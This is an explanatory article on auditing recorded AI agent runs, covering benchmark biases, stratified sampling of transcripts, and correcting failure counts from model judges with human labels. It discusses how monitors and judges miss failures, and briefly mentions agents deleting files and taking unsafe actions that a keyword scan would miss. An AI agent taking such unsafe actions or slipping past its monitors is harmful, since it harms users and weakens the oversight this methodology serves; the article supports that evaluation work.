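Easy guesses can also inflate a score. *ReplayRCA* cites a finding that always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. On SearchAuditBench, the same guess would find the exact critical step in only 17% of runs. Measurement problems are common enough that *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents, lists them as one of its six groups of problems.

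### What failed runs alone cannot show

SearchAuditBench leaves out the 1,614 runs that the evaluator marked as correct, so it can't show how often the agents fail or whether a habit makes failure more likely. For example, poor handling of candidate answers, such as settling on one too early, caused 27% of the failures, but it wouldn't help predict failure if it were equally common in successful runs.

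A benchmark that contains only flawed runs also can't be used to measure how often a detector raises false alarms. On TRAVERSE's software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the flawed runs, but its published precision implies that it flagged about 55% of the clean ones.

An auditor who has only failed runs also misses recoveries, and so can't tell how often agents recover from the mistakes in those runs. Rahman and colleagues found that agents went on to solve 72% of software tasks after a first mistake, but only 19% of terminal tasks. Within each group, whether the agent noticed the mistake made almost no difference. They attribute the gap to the environment, since an agent can see from a failing software test that its fix did not work.

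Liang and colleagues also discarded failed runs in which several errors seemed equally important. The remaining runs are easier to label, but they make failures look more orderly than they are.

### Choosing which runs to read

Suppose an engineer has 10,000 recorded runs and time to read 300. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. But if only 1,000 of the runs are long, the sample will include about 30 of them, which is very few for studying late failures.

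The engineer could instead read 150 long runs and 150 short ones, chosen at random from each group. Each long run in the sample then stands for about 6.7 runs, and each short one for 60. If 15 of the long runs and 3 of the short ones failed, the estimated total is 15 × 6.7 + 3 × 60, or about 280 failures in 10,000 runs (2.8%). Without these weights, the estimate would be 18 failures in 300 runs, or 6%.

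This design cuts the standard error of the failure rate among long runs from about 5.5 percentage points to 2.4, but slightly raises the standard error of the overall failure rate, from 0.95 points to 1.06.

The same weighting works for runs that look unusual because the agent repeated an action or deleted files, as long as every run still has a known chance of selection. In Rahman and colleagues' safety audit, a simple keyword scan would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so reading only the runs it flagged would leave most of the harm undiscovered.

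A model judge can read all 10,000 runs, but someone has to check the runs it passes as well as those it flags. Suppose it flags 300, and an engineer reads a random 300 of the other 9,700 and finds no failures. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the passed runs, or about 97, may still have failed, at 95% confidence.

If 180 of the 300 flagged runs are real failures, the true total could be between 180 and 277. The judge may have missed about a third of all failures even though the check found none. To lower the upper limit on missed failures to about 10, the engineer would have to read roughly 2,500 of the passed runs.

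This calculation assumes that the human reader recognises every failure in the sample. If the reader misses one failure in five, the limit rises from 97 to about 121. Having two people read the same runs independently helps to show how often readers miss failures.

### Judge errors in longer transcripts

On TRAVERSE, the best judge found the exact first mistake in 63.2% of the flawed science runs, which averaged 12 steps, but in only 26.8% of the flawed software runs, which averaged 28. Part of this drop is expected because longer runs have more steps to choose from and the subjects differ. Rahman and colleagues say that errors in locating the mistake are also largest on the longest runs within each subject, but their preprint has a placeholder where the supporting figure should be.

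They also conclude that the difficulty of judging whether a run failed does not depend on its length. Their reason is that terminal and software runs are about equally long, yet the best F1 score was 88.2% on terminal runs and only 69.9% on software runs. F1 combines the share of flawed runs caught with the share of flags that are correct. But three-quarters of the terminal runs in the benchmark are flawed, compared with about half of the software runs, so a judge that flagged every run would score 85.7% on terminal runs and 67.5% on software runs. Most of the gap could therefore come from the different shares of flawed runs. Comparing two groups of similar length also reveals little about the effect of length.

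If the judge's accuracy depends on run length, using a single figure for it can badly bias a failure count. Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures in short runs and 50% in long ones, and 100 runs of each kind have failed. It flags 140 of them. An engineer who tested the judge only on short runs would divide 140 by 0.9 and estimate 156 failures instead of 200. Measuring the judge's accuracy separately on short and long runs avoids this error.

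### Correcting the failure rate with human labels

If human labels show how often the judge catches failures and how often it flags good runs, the engineer can correct its count:

failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate).

If a judge with GPT-5.5's error rates on TRAVERSE's software runs flagged 60% of new runs, the estimated failure rate would be about 19%. But the false-alarm rate comes from 294 clean runs and is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. Because of that uncertainty alone, the true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to a third. The estimate also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new runs as on the labelled ones.

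Labeling random samples of the new runs themselves, both those the judge flagged and those it passed, is usually safer. In the example with 10,000 runs, suppose the engineer reads 100 of the 300 flagged runs and finds 60 failures, which implies 180 among all the flagged runs. If 3 of 300 passed runs also failed, that implies another 97 among the 9,700 passed runs. The estimate is 277 failures, or 2.8%, with a standard error of about 0.6 points. Reading 400 runs chosen at random, without using the judge, would give a standard error of about 0.8 points.

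The judge reduces how much people have to read, but its errors don't bias the estimate, because human readers check a random sample from each group. A poor judge would only make the estimate less precise. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the three failures among the passed runs, so the engineer should spend any extra reading time on passed runs, especially those with the longest transcripts.
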